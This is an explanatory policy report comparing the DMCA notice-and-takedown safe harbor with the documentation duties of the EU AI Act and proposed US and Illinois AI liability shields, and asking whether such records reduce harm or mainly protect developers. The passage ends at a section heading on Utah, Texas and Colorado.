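# Documented due diligence in generative AI: does it make models safer or developers harder to sue?

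## Protection from lawsuits in exchange for a documented procedure

Documented due diligence means taking steps to find and reduce risks, and recording those steps so that others can check them. Laws on generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) increasingly require it of developers. Some laws and proposals also give a company some protection from lawsuits if it followed the procedure and kept the record. It is hard to tell from the outside whether such a procedure reduces harm or mainly protects the company, because the records can look equally orderly in both cases.

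Since 1998, copyright law has offered websites that store other people's uploads protection from lawsuits by copyright owners in exchange for following a documented procedure. This section starts with copyright because the arrangement is old enough for researchers to have studied its results.

### The bargain of 1998

In the 1990s copyright owners feared that easy digital copying would lead to infringement on a huge scale, and internet companies feared being held liable for it, according to *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. A US court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. A website liable for 1,000 songs would owe $750,000 at the ordinary minimum.

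Congress answered with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Its Section 512 creates a safe harbor, a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers* describes the arrangement as a "grand bargain" between the content industries and internet companies. The section covers services that carry data, cache it, host it for users or link to it. Hosting matters most here, and the statute, in GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, sets out its notice-and-takedown procedure as follows.

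The host first registers an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints. A rightsholder who finds an infringing upload sends that agent a written notice. The notice must identify the copyrighted work and the offending material, precisely enough for the host to find it. The sender must sign the notice, give contact details, and state a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law authorizes the use. The sender must also state that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that he or she is authorized to act for the owner. If a notice lacks these essentials, a court cannot treat it as proof that the host knew of the infringement, but a host that receives a nearly complete notice must try to get the missing information.

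The host must then remove the material "expeditiously", but the statute does not set a number of days. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's public guide to the procedure, *Section 512 of Title 17*, the time allowed depends on the type and size of the service, and larger services generally have to act faster.

The host then tells the uploader about the removal, and the uploader can accept it or send a counter-notice, a formal reply asking the host to restore the material. The uploader must state under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, whereas the rightsholder's perjury clause covers only the authority to act for the owner. The uploader must also give a name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host forwards the counter-notice to the rightsholder and must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days,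 unless the rightsholder reports having sued the uploader in the meantime. Anyone on either side who knowingly misrepresents a material fact owes damages to those it injured.

The host must also have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers and "reasonably" carry it out. It must not ignore infringement that it already knows about, or profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It does not have to monitor for infringement to keep its protection.

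In return, the host owes no damages, costs or lawyers' fees for its users' infringement. A court can still order it to block particular material, close a particular account, or take another step if that is the least burdensome effective remedy. The host is also not liable to the uploader if it removes material in good faith after a notice and then follows the counter-notice steps, even if the material turns out to be lawful.

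The procedure is voluntary. A host may ignore every notice and have its liability decided under ordinary copyright law, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026 that the safe harbor is only a defense and creates no liability of its own. But the terms strongly favor removal. A host that removes material on request is protected from both parties, while one that refuses because it thinks the claim is wrong loses the safe harbor for that material and may be liable if it is mistaken. The procedure never requires the host to find out whether the claim is true.

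Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act exempts hosts from liability for illegal content of every kind, depending on what the host knew and how quickly it acted. The duties to handle notices, give reasons and hear complaints are separate and apply whether or not a host seeks the exemption. Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive removes the exemption for copyright on content-sharing platforms. A platform without a license must show that it made "best efforts" to get one and to keep out the works that rightsholders have identified.

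### One video, from upload to restoration

On February 7, 2007, Stephanie Lenz uploaded a 29-second video to YouTube of her two young children dancing in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy", according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (Justia).

Universal, the music company that enforced Prince's copyrights at the time, had an assistant in its legal department search YouTube every day. He looked for videos in which a Prince song was recognizable and was either the focus or a significant part of the video. He skipped videos that had only a second of music or a song drowned out by bar noise. His guidelines did not explicitly mention fair use, the US rule that permits some uses of a work without the owner's consent. In Lenz's video, the song played loudly throughout, the title named it, and she could be heard asking her thirteen-month-old what he thought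 of the music. The assistant included the video in a notice that listed more than 200 others.

YouTube removed the video and emailed Lenz on June 5. She sent a counter-notice two days later. Universal objected that she had not properly acknowledged the penalty of perjury, and the video stayed down. Lenz then found a lawyer who would work for free, sent a second counter-notice on June 27, and had her video back in mid-July, about six weeks after the email.

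She sued Universal that same month for misrepresentation. In its amended opinion of March 2016, the appeals court held that a rightsholder must consider fair use before sending a notice. It left for trial whether Universal had honestly formed the belief stated in its notice. Almost nine years after she sued, the judges were still considering Universal's state of mind and had not reached the question of whether the clip was lawful.

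YouTube was not a defendant. It had acted on the notice, told the uploader, passed on the counter-notice and restored the video roughly when the statute required, and it never had to decide whether a video of a toddler dancing to Prince infringed copyright. One dispute cannot show how often this happens, and cases that reach an appeals court are unusual. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) drew on interviews, surveys and a random sample from over 100 million notices, and concluded that whether the system works depends heavily on who uses it and how.

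### Process, outcome and paper compliance

What YouTube satisfied was a test of process. A process duty is a legal duty to follow and record a procedure. An outcome duty is a duty to reach a result, such as not discriminating, and the reason for failing is in principle no excuse. (Section 512 is strictly a set of conditions for a benefit rather than a duty, since a host can decline. The EU's separate duties on platforms do bind, with fines that can in principle reach 6% of annual revenue, as Keller and Barata, in *Digital Services Act (DSA)*, note.)

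*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study that Microsoft helped to fund, gives an example of an outcome duty. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument and held the authority responsible because it had deployed the system and used its output. Reed and colleagues class the EU AI Act as mainly process regulation. They write that most of its duties on organizations that use high-risk AI systems guarantee that monitoring exists, but not that nobody comes to harm.

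The distinction is less sharp in practice, because regulators issue guidance on how to reach the required outcome and then are more lenient with firms that followed it. Reed and colleagues think this reduces many outcome duties to something like due diligence, a standard stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute obligation.

Regulating process lets an inspector check a procedure before anyone gets hurt. A duty tied to outcomes applies only afterwards, which is a serious drawback when the harm is severe or irreversible. The risk of regulating process is paper compliance, where a company meets its duty with documents that change little in what it does. The abstract of *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) summarizes a similar argument from the sociologist Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), that employers responded to US civil rights law with policies and offices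 that appeared to forbid discrimination but did little to reduce it. Edelman also argued that courts came to treat those structures as a sign of compliance. If she is right, companies' own procedures end up defining what the law requires.

There are signs of the same thing in AI companies, though the evidence is limited. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 empirical studies. In more than 120 of them, companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other development, and in some, practitioners feared that their own reviews were becoming box-ticking. The search for studies ended in August 2025, and most of the studies concern older predictive systems, so the findings may not apply to the laboratories that build large generative models. The review also contains contrary evidence that the prospect of regulation alone led companies to hire staff,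 write policies and set aside money for responsible AI.

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) provides a smaller piece of evidence. Software practitioners sorted regulatory requirements by impact and effort, and they placed technical documentation and formal risk management in the low-impact, high-effort category, labelled "Money Pit". They rated human oversight and telling users that they are dealing with an AI much more favourably. These ratings are the opinions of people who build products, and a document that is useless to an engineer may be exactly what an investigator needs after an accident. The ratings therefore do not show that documentation prevents no harm, but they do suggest that engineers will complete it without much conviction.

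### Who might sue an AI developer

Lawmakers are starting to require documented procedures from developers of generative AI, as they did from hosts in 1998. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks and be built into many products) to document how they trained and tested them. The people who might sue these developers have quite different complaints from those who might sue hosts.

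Authors, artists, musicians and publishers may object to training itself, because a developer copies very large numbers of works to train a model. The dispute is over whether the developer needed permission. Section 512 protects services from liability for material their users store, so it fits poorly when the developer did the copying. Being careful also gives the developer little protection, because a court can find infringement without finding carelessness, although willfulness raises the damages.

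Other claims concern what a model produces. Someone whom a chatbot falsely describes as a criminal may sue for defamation, and an illustrator may sue over an image that reproduces a protected character. When a user uses the tool to infringe copyright, the Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to hold the AI company responsible.

A user injured after acting on dangerous medical advice, or the family of someone who died after long conversations with a chatbot, may also claim that the developer was negligent or the product defective. Negligence depends on whether the developer took reasonable care, so a record of the risks it found and the tests it ran is central evidence. That record could decide such a case, even though it would be nearly worthless in a lawsuit about training data.

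Documentation could also hurt the company that wrote it. Reed and colleagues point out that thorough monitoring prevents a firm from pleading ignorance, so a firm may prefer to know less. Without a safe harbor, a careful record of a danger that the developer noticed but did not address helps the plaintiff.

### What would count as safer, and as harder to sue

"Safer" means fewer or less severe harms. Evidence that a due diligence duty makes models safer has to measure harms, such as injuries, infringing copies and false accusations, and compare them before and after the duty began, or between companies that have the duty and similar ones that do not. The number of documents a company has published doesn't measure harm. A document is better evidence if it shows a risk the company found, the change it made in response, and a later fall in the resulting harm.

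"Harder to sue" here means that the same amount of harm leads to fewer successful claims. A claim is successful if it ends in a judgment or settlement for the person harmed. The definition holds harm constant because a fall in lawsuits might only mean that fewer people got hurt.

| | Harms in a year | Successful claims | Claims per 100 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 1,000 | 50 | 5 |
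| Safer only | 800 | 40 | 5 |
| Harder to sue only | 1,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Both | 800 | 16 | 2 |

Successful claims fall in all three cases after the law, so a count of court victories cannot distinguish them. In the last row, the law both improves safety and shields the developer. It spares 200 people from harm, but 24 of the 800 who are still harmed lose claims they would have won under the old rules. The table leaves out the longer-run risk that, if harm costs the company less, the company has less reason to keep reducing it.

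Real counts are harder to interpret. A duty to look for problems tends to turn up more of them, so recorded incidents can rise while actual harm falls, and a count by someone other than the company is much more useful than the company's own. Some harms never produce a claimant because the victim cannot trace them to a particular model. A procedure can also reduce one harm by causing another. In copyright, taking down more material protects owners from infringement but can lead to over-removal, where a host deletes lawful material to avoid liability, which hurts uploaders like Lenz. A takedown system that halved piracy by deleting anything that anyone complained about would do well on a count of infringements and badly on a count of wrongful removals, which most hosts have no reason to keep.

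## What a provider must write down under the EU AI Act

Since August 2, 2025, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required providers of general-purpose AI models to keep several records about each new model. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Unlike the US takedown procedure, which a website can decline if it is willing to risk a lawsuit, these records are mandatory whether or not anyone sues. Giving a model away does not by itself exempt the provider. Providers based outside the EU have the same duties and must normally appoint a representative in the EU before release.

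The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises these providers. The usefulness of the records depends partly on who reads them and on whether they cover results or steps the provider took, such as filtering its data. Most of the results are scores on tests that the provider ran or commissioned. Only the incident report, which providers of the most capable models must file, has to describe harm that someone has suffered.

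### Which models the duties cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A company can't easily measure that, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a computing threshold. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a text prompt. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computing.

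The computing figure is only a guide. One of the Commission's examples is a speech-transcription model trained with ten times that much computing, which the rules don't cover because it does one narrow job. They do cover a smaller model if it proves widely capable. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though they don't bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

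A company that concludes its model is too narrow for the rules to cover doesn't have to file that conclusion anywhere. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises providers to document how they decided which of their models the rules currently cover, but that record could be a single sentence that no outsider ever reads.

Most companies that adapt another firm's model do not have these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, they become providers only if the modification takes more than a third as much computing as went into the original, and even then they document only the change.

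### Notifying the Commission

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first figure. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, which carry extra duties. The presumption stands until the provider disproves it.

Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing long before training ends, so the Commission expects them to add up the total and notify it before the main training run starts. This notification, the first document, can therefore predate the model.

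The provider only has to give the estimated number of training operations, to two significant figures, and explain how it reached the estimate. The count includes later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private training data, even samples the company discarded. It leaves out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of any larger model whose outputs the new one learned from. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. A provider that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 could have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 11.7 × 10^24, which may put it above the 10^25 threshold, so it has to keep monitoring its compute use.

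The notice goes to the Commission. The public sees only a list of systemic-risk models, which the Commission must publish and keep current. Because the notice records how much computing goes into the model, a provider would come close to satisfying the rule by giving that figure and a line on method, without mentioning any dangers.

A provider that contests the presumption must write much more. The Commission wants actual or forecast test scores showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. It won't accept the argument that safeguards make a powerful model harmless, and the extra duties continue while the Commission decides.

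Whether the notice stays meaningful depends on how many models cross the 10^25 threshold. Much of the detail about systemic-risk duties comes from the Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025 and which providers can voluntarily use to show they meet the general-purpose model duties. The experts who led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter* wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the European Commission to act before that happened.

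### One file for the regulator and one for customers

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties that apply even to providers of models below the systemic-risk threshold. Two of them require files about how the model works. The first file is technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, and the European Union's *Annex XI* lists its minimum contents. The second, which the European Union's *Annex XII* describes, is shorter and is for companies that build products on the model.

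| Item | Regulator's file | Customers' file |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, usage policy, license, architecture, number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Origin, cleaning, amount, selection, checks for bias | Type, origin, cleaning |
| Design choices and the reasons for them | Yes | Not listed |
| Computing and energy used | Yes | Not listed |
| Evaluation results | Yes | Not listed |
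| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Not listed | Yes |

For a systemic-risk model, the provider must also describe its evaluation methods in detail in the regulator's file, including how it looked for the model's limitations. It must do the same for any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

Under the Code, a provider hands over the file meant for regulators only when the AI Office asks for it, and the request must state its legal basis and purpose, according to the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, the standard form for these items. National authorities ask through the AI Office. So a provider could keep the file for the ten years the Code requires without anyone outside the company ever reading it.

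Most of the file describes the steps the provider took, along with test scores. Annex XI requires detail "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so files can differ widely. On training data, a thin file might state only that the company used publicly available web text and filtered it for quality. A useful one would name the sources, give the number of documents each filter removed, and record what reviewers found wrong with the remainder and what the company then changed. The practitioners surveyed for *Engaged AI Governance* tended to think documentation was a waste of time, and an engineer who agrees will be tempted to write the thin file.

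The provider must offer the customers' file without waiting for a request. Suppose a software firm wants to build a chatbot that tells patients whether to see a doctor. Article 53 entitles the firm to enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, subject to the provider's trade secrets. But the minimum list in Annex XII doesn't include test results or known failures. A provider could cover nearly every item on it with a technical manual and a usage policy without telling the firm how often the model gives a wrong dose. If the firm asks for more, a provider that follows the Code normally has 14 days to supply what the firm needs to integrate the model and meet its own duties (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

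Free and open-source models are exempt from both files if anyone can download, use, modify and share them and the developer doesn't charge for them. The reasoning is that anyone can inspect the model itself. Models that reach the systemic-risk threshold are not exempt, and developers of exempt models must still write the copyright policy and the public summary.

### The copyright policy

EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the owner has reserved the right. Article 53 requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in particular for finding and respecting those reservations. It doesn't require the provider to publish the policy or send it to anyone.

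The Code's copyright chapter turns this into five measures. Signatories write the policy and make named people or departments responsible for it. When they collect web pages, they do not bypass paywalls, and they exclude sites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers. They obey machine-readable reservations such as robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated crawlers what they may collect. They try to stop their models from producing infringing copies, and they forbid users from making them. They also give copyright owners a contact point for complaints.

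That contact point resembles the notice stage of notice and takedown. The provider must consider complaints fairly and answer within a reasonable time, though it may disregard groundless or repetitive ones. The measure sets no deadline for removing anything and gives no immunity to a provider that responds.

Four of the five measures concern steps the provider takes. The other, on infringing outputs, is aimed at a result but sets no rate that the provider has to reach. A provider with a thin policy would promise little beyond respecting robots.txt. That would help a newspaper that controls its own website, but not a novelist whose book someone has pirated on another site, because she can't edit that site's robots.txt file.

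### The public summary of training content

The training-content summary is the only document in Article 53 that has to be public. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help copyright owners and others exercise their legal rights. Providers must use the template that the AI Office issued on July 24, 2025, whereas following the Code is voluntary. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form in three sections.

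Section 1 identifies the provider and the model. It gives the version and release date, the kinds of data used (text, images, audio or video), a rough size, and the languages covered.

Section 2 lists the sources in six parts:

- **2.1, public datasets.** The provider names the large ones and may describe smaller ones together.
- **2.2, private datasets.** It indicates whether it licensed content from rightsholders. It has to list datasets from other third parties only if they are already publicly known, and may otherwise describe them in general terms, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes.
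- **2.3, scraped data.** It explains how its crawlers worked and when they ran, and lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- **2.4, user data.** It reports whether it trained on people's conversations with the model or on data from its other services, such as email or social media.
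- **2.5, synthetic data.** It discloses training on material that other AI models generated, and identifies those models.
- **2.6, other sources.** This covers whatever the earlier parts miss.

Section 3 covers processing: how the provider respected reservations of rights, and what it did to remove illegal content.

All of this concerns inputs and steps, and the form does not extend to individual works. If a provider scraped two million domains, its list would name 200,000 of them, and the owners of the other 1.8 million would learn nothing from it. An illustrator with a small portfolio site would probably be among those owners. Even if her site were listed, she would learn only that the company collected something from it, not which pictures. The list would be much more useful to a large news publisher.

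Even the ranking is uncertain. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the template does not specify whether "size" means file size, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) or something else. A photography site could rank near the top by file size and near the bottom by tokens.

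A provider that keeps training a model after release has to update the summary of its training data every six months, or sooner after a material change. Blankvoort and colleagues based their 242-criterion quality test on the difference between good-faith summaries and bad-faith ones, which leave fields blank or fill them with ambiguous wording. For example, "a broad mixture of online sources" would fill a field without identifying any source.

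### What the most capable models add

Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives providers of systemic-risk models four further duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The working detail is in the Code's safety chapter, and providers that follow it produce three main documents.

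The first is a safety framework, a developer's statement of which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. Signatories must cover at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of many people or of powerful decision-makers. For each danger, the provider sets measurable levels of capability, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and describes the safeguards it would apply at each level.

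The second is the Model Report, which the provider writes for a particular model before release. In it, the provider must justify the claim that the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report contains the evaluation results, a description of the safeguards and their limits, and any independent evaluators' reports, or the provider's reasons for not using an independent evaluator. The AI Office also gets at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Raw examples are much harder to embellish than a summary, so this small requirement could matter more than many of the longer ones.

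One rule in the chapter comes close to requiring an outcome. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. But the signatory also writes the test of acceptability. It has to justify the test and include a margin for error, but a signatory with a thin framework would do both in general language and set the levels so high that ordinary progress never reaches them.

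The AI Office receives the framework and the Model Report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions in the report. The public gets shortened versions only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Companies can remove anything from these versions that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets if published.

The incident report is the third. Article 55 requires it "without undue delay", and the Code converts that into days, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved:

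| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The first report identifies the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, and what the provider has done or plans to do in response. Until the incident is resolved, the provider updates the report at least every four weeks and adds an analysis of the root cause. The final version is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The provider sends these reports to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities.

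A series of incident reports could show a risk, a response and a later fall in harm, which would be the most useful evidence for judging the law. The weakness is that the reporting deadline doesn't start until the company knows its model was involved, so a company that learns of fewer incidents reports fewer. The Code tries to limit this by having signatories search police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and by giving outsiders a way to report incidents. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A report could still reveal little, for example by attributing the injury to misuse, naming no cause on the company's side and recording no change to the model.

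The provider describes its cybersecurity protections, and the attackers it has prepared for, in the Model Report rather than in a separate report. At a minimum, these attackers include insiders and a criminal team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. The chapter exempts a model from these protections if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download. A thin account lists security certificates but leaves out whether anyone has tried to break in.

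### The Code of Practice and who signed it

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The transparency chapter covers documentation for the regulator and customers, and the copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. Both are for all providers. The safety and security chapter covers the Article 55 obligations and is meant for the few providers with systemic-risk models.

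If a company signs the Code, the AI Office mainly checks whether it is keeping to it. A company that doesn't sign has more to write, because it has to explain its own methods to the AI Office, for instance by comparing them with the Code measure by measure, and can expect more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) on signing. Signing protects a company only under the AI Act, and the Commission's guidelines expressly don't apply to other EU laws, including those on liability.

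The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice had about 26 signatories in August 2025, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It did not list DeepSeek or Alibaba, two major Chinese developers.

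Meta refused to sign the Code. Newswav reported that the company thought the Code would slow new development and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI. Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements and publish a summary using the compulsory template.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a post on X, it supported the safety part but objected that other requirements would damage innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. The chapter it signed requires by far the most demanding documents, which go mainly to the AI Office. xAI declined the chapters that deal with its customers and with copyright owners, so it has to show compliance with those duties in some other way.

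### High-risk systems and the timetable

The Act sets separate duties for high-risk AI systems, which include tools that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help decide who receives public benefits. These duties depend on how a system is used, so a general-purpose model becomes relevant when someone builds it into such a tool. The requirements cover data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness, according to the summary in the proposal to change the dates, a Council of the European Union document.

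The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, build in automatic logging and write a technical file that authorities can see. It must also design the system so that a person can supervise it, and give users instructions that include its level of accuracy. Before sale it has to assess whether the system conforms to the rules, in some cases with an outside body. The requirement of an appropriate level of accuracy comes closest to requiring a result, while the other duties concern process. Weak compliance could consist of a list of risks copied from an earlier product and a human supervisor who approves whatever the system recommends.

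None of the high-risk duties applies yet. According to the European Commission, a set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus delayed them after consultations in 2025 revealed difficulties in putting them into practice. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models |
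| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
| August 2, 2027 | General-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 must comply |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties begin for most high-risk systems (originally August 2, 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems inside regulated products (originally August 2, 2027) |

The delay also weakens the customers' file, which is already due and is partly meant to help companies that build on a model meet their own obligations. Until December 2027, a firm making a hiring tool has no high-risk technical file to complete, so it has less reason to complain if the model's provider tells it very little.

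### An invented provider, from budget to incident

Brackwater is an imaginary Canadian company with several thousand employees. It has signed all three chapters of the Code and plans to sell access to a new language model in the EU from July 1, 2027.

On January 11, 2027, Brackwater's managers approve a computing budget. The main training run will take 2.4 × 10^25 operations, generating private training data will take 0.2 × 10^25, and later fine-tuning will take 0.4 × 10^25. The total is 3 × 10^25, three times the systemic-risk threshold. The 0.5 × 10^25 budgeted for safety testing doesn't count. Even if the total turned out 30% lower, it would be 2.1 × 10^25, still above the threshold. Brackwater now knows that it will exceed the threshold, so it has until January 25 to notify the Commission. Training starts on February 1.

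| Document | Date | Reader | What it mainly records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a systemic-risk model | January 25, 2027, at the latest | Commission | Amount of computing |
| Copyright policy | In force by February 1, and in practice before Brackwater collects its data | Company staff, and the AI Office if it asks | Steps |
| Safety framework | Approved by February 22, with the AI Office by March 1 | AI Office, and the public in shortened form if necessary | Planned steps |
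| Technical documentation | Complete before July 1 | AI Office on request | Steps and test results |
| Information for customers | July 1 | Companies building on the model | Properties of the model |
| Training-content summary | July 1 | Public | Data sources and steps |
| Model Report | July 1 | AI Office, and the public in shortened form if necessary | Steps, test results and reasons for release |

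Brackwater has four weeks after notifying to approve the framework, and then five business days to give the AI Office access to it. The copyright policy must apply throughout the model's life, which in the Commission's view begins with the main training run. If the Model Report is late, the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it thinks the company is acting in good faith and has an interim version. Brackwater also needs its EU representative in place before July 1.

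Brackwater still has documentation duties after release. If it keeps training the model, it must update the public summary by January 1, 2028. Brackwater must update the Model Report by the same date if the model is still one of its most capable and the model's abilities or behavior have changed. It must review the framework by July 1, 2028, and keep the technical documentation until at least July 2037.

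On September 6, 2027, Brackwater learns that a man died after following the model's advice to stop taking his heart medication. Brackwater must send regulators a first incident report by September 16. If the case is still open, it must send an update by October 14 with whatever it has found out about why the model gave that advice. The Code gives the man's family no right to see these reports, though they can read the list of websites in the training summary and perhaps a shortened Model Report.

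## Finding out what the record is worth in court

The family of the man who stopped taking his heart medication can still sue Brackwater, and a court may then order the company to hand over much of what it has written. Whether the paperwork helps the family or the company depends on the legal effect lawmakers have given it.

Immunity means a company that kept the required record owes no compensation, even if it was careless. An affirmative defense is narrower. It lets a company that broke a rule escape liability in a particular kind of case by proving a list of facts. A rebuttable presumption of care means the court assumes the company was careful until the other side disproves it. Some records only reduce a fine. Others have no special status, and a judge or jury weighs them with the other evidence. In the worst case for the company, its record becomes evidence against it.

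| Legal effect | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Section 512, for hosts of users' uploads | In force |
| Immunity | RISE Act (US) and SB 3444 (Illinois), for AI developers | Bills stalled in committee |
| Affirmative defense | Utah's rule for mental health chatbots | In force |
| Presumption of care | Texas's AI statute | In force |
| Presumption of care | Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Repealed before it took effect |
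| Lower fine | Article 101 of the EU AI Act | In force |
| Ordinary evidence | Colorado's replacement law | Due to apply from January 1, 2027 |
| Evidence against its author | EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products released after December 8, 2026 |

### Immunity for publishing documents

Section 512 is technically a defense that the host has to prove, but in practice it gives immunity even to a host that could easily have done more about infringement. Two American bills would offer AI developers something similar.

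US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. The bill would give AI developers immunity for errors their product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client, unless the developer was reckless. To qualify, the developer must publish a model card, which describes the training data, test results, limitations and safeguards. It must also publish the model specification, which contains the standing instructions that shape the product's behavior, and warn professionals about known failures. It can redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.

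These conditions are real, and *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), a press release from the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, stressed that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity". But the conditions require disclosure, and a developer can disclose a flaw without repairing it. Suppose a developer finds in March that its medical assistant confuses two drugs with similar names. It has 30 days to update its documents. If it does, and a patient gets the wrong drug in June, the patient can sue the doctor but not the developer, unless a court thinks leaving the flaw in place was reckless.

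As of April 2026, the bill had no cosponsors and had not advanced since its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill better known as SB 3444, would shield AI developers from liability for some disasters. It covers models that took more than 10^26 operations or $100 million to train. The disaster must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or have done something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime for a person. The developer would not be liable if it had published a safety protocol, followed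 it before release and published a report on its tests, and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

A thin protocol would probably be enough. The bill requires only "a high-level summary" of topics such as testing, and an illustrative summary of what the developer may do if a model reaches a danger threshold. A developer that has written such a protocol can also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU's Code of Practice. Signing the code, which counts only under the AI Act in Europe, would therefore help a developer defeat claims in Illinois by people injured in a disaster.

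OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it, as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. OpenAI argued that the bill reduces the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available to people and businesses. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported another bill that would make developers liable for certain injuries to children. Anat Lior and Gabriel Weil, two law professors who work on AI liability, opposed the liability shield. Lior said that the law on highly dangerous activities does not usually consider a company's state of mind, so a test of intent or recklessness sets a very low bar. Weil objected to giving developers near-total protection in return for meeting a weak requirement.

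The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on May 22, 2026, according to the bill's status page, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July the state enacted a different law, SB 315, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. The law gives people injured by AI no new way to sue, as Legal Examiner's *Illinois' New AI Law Starts January 2027* (2026) points out.

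### Defenses and presumptions in Utah, Texas and Colorado

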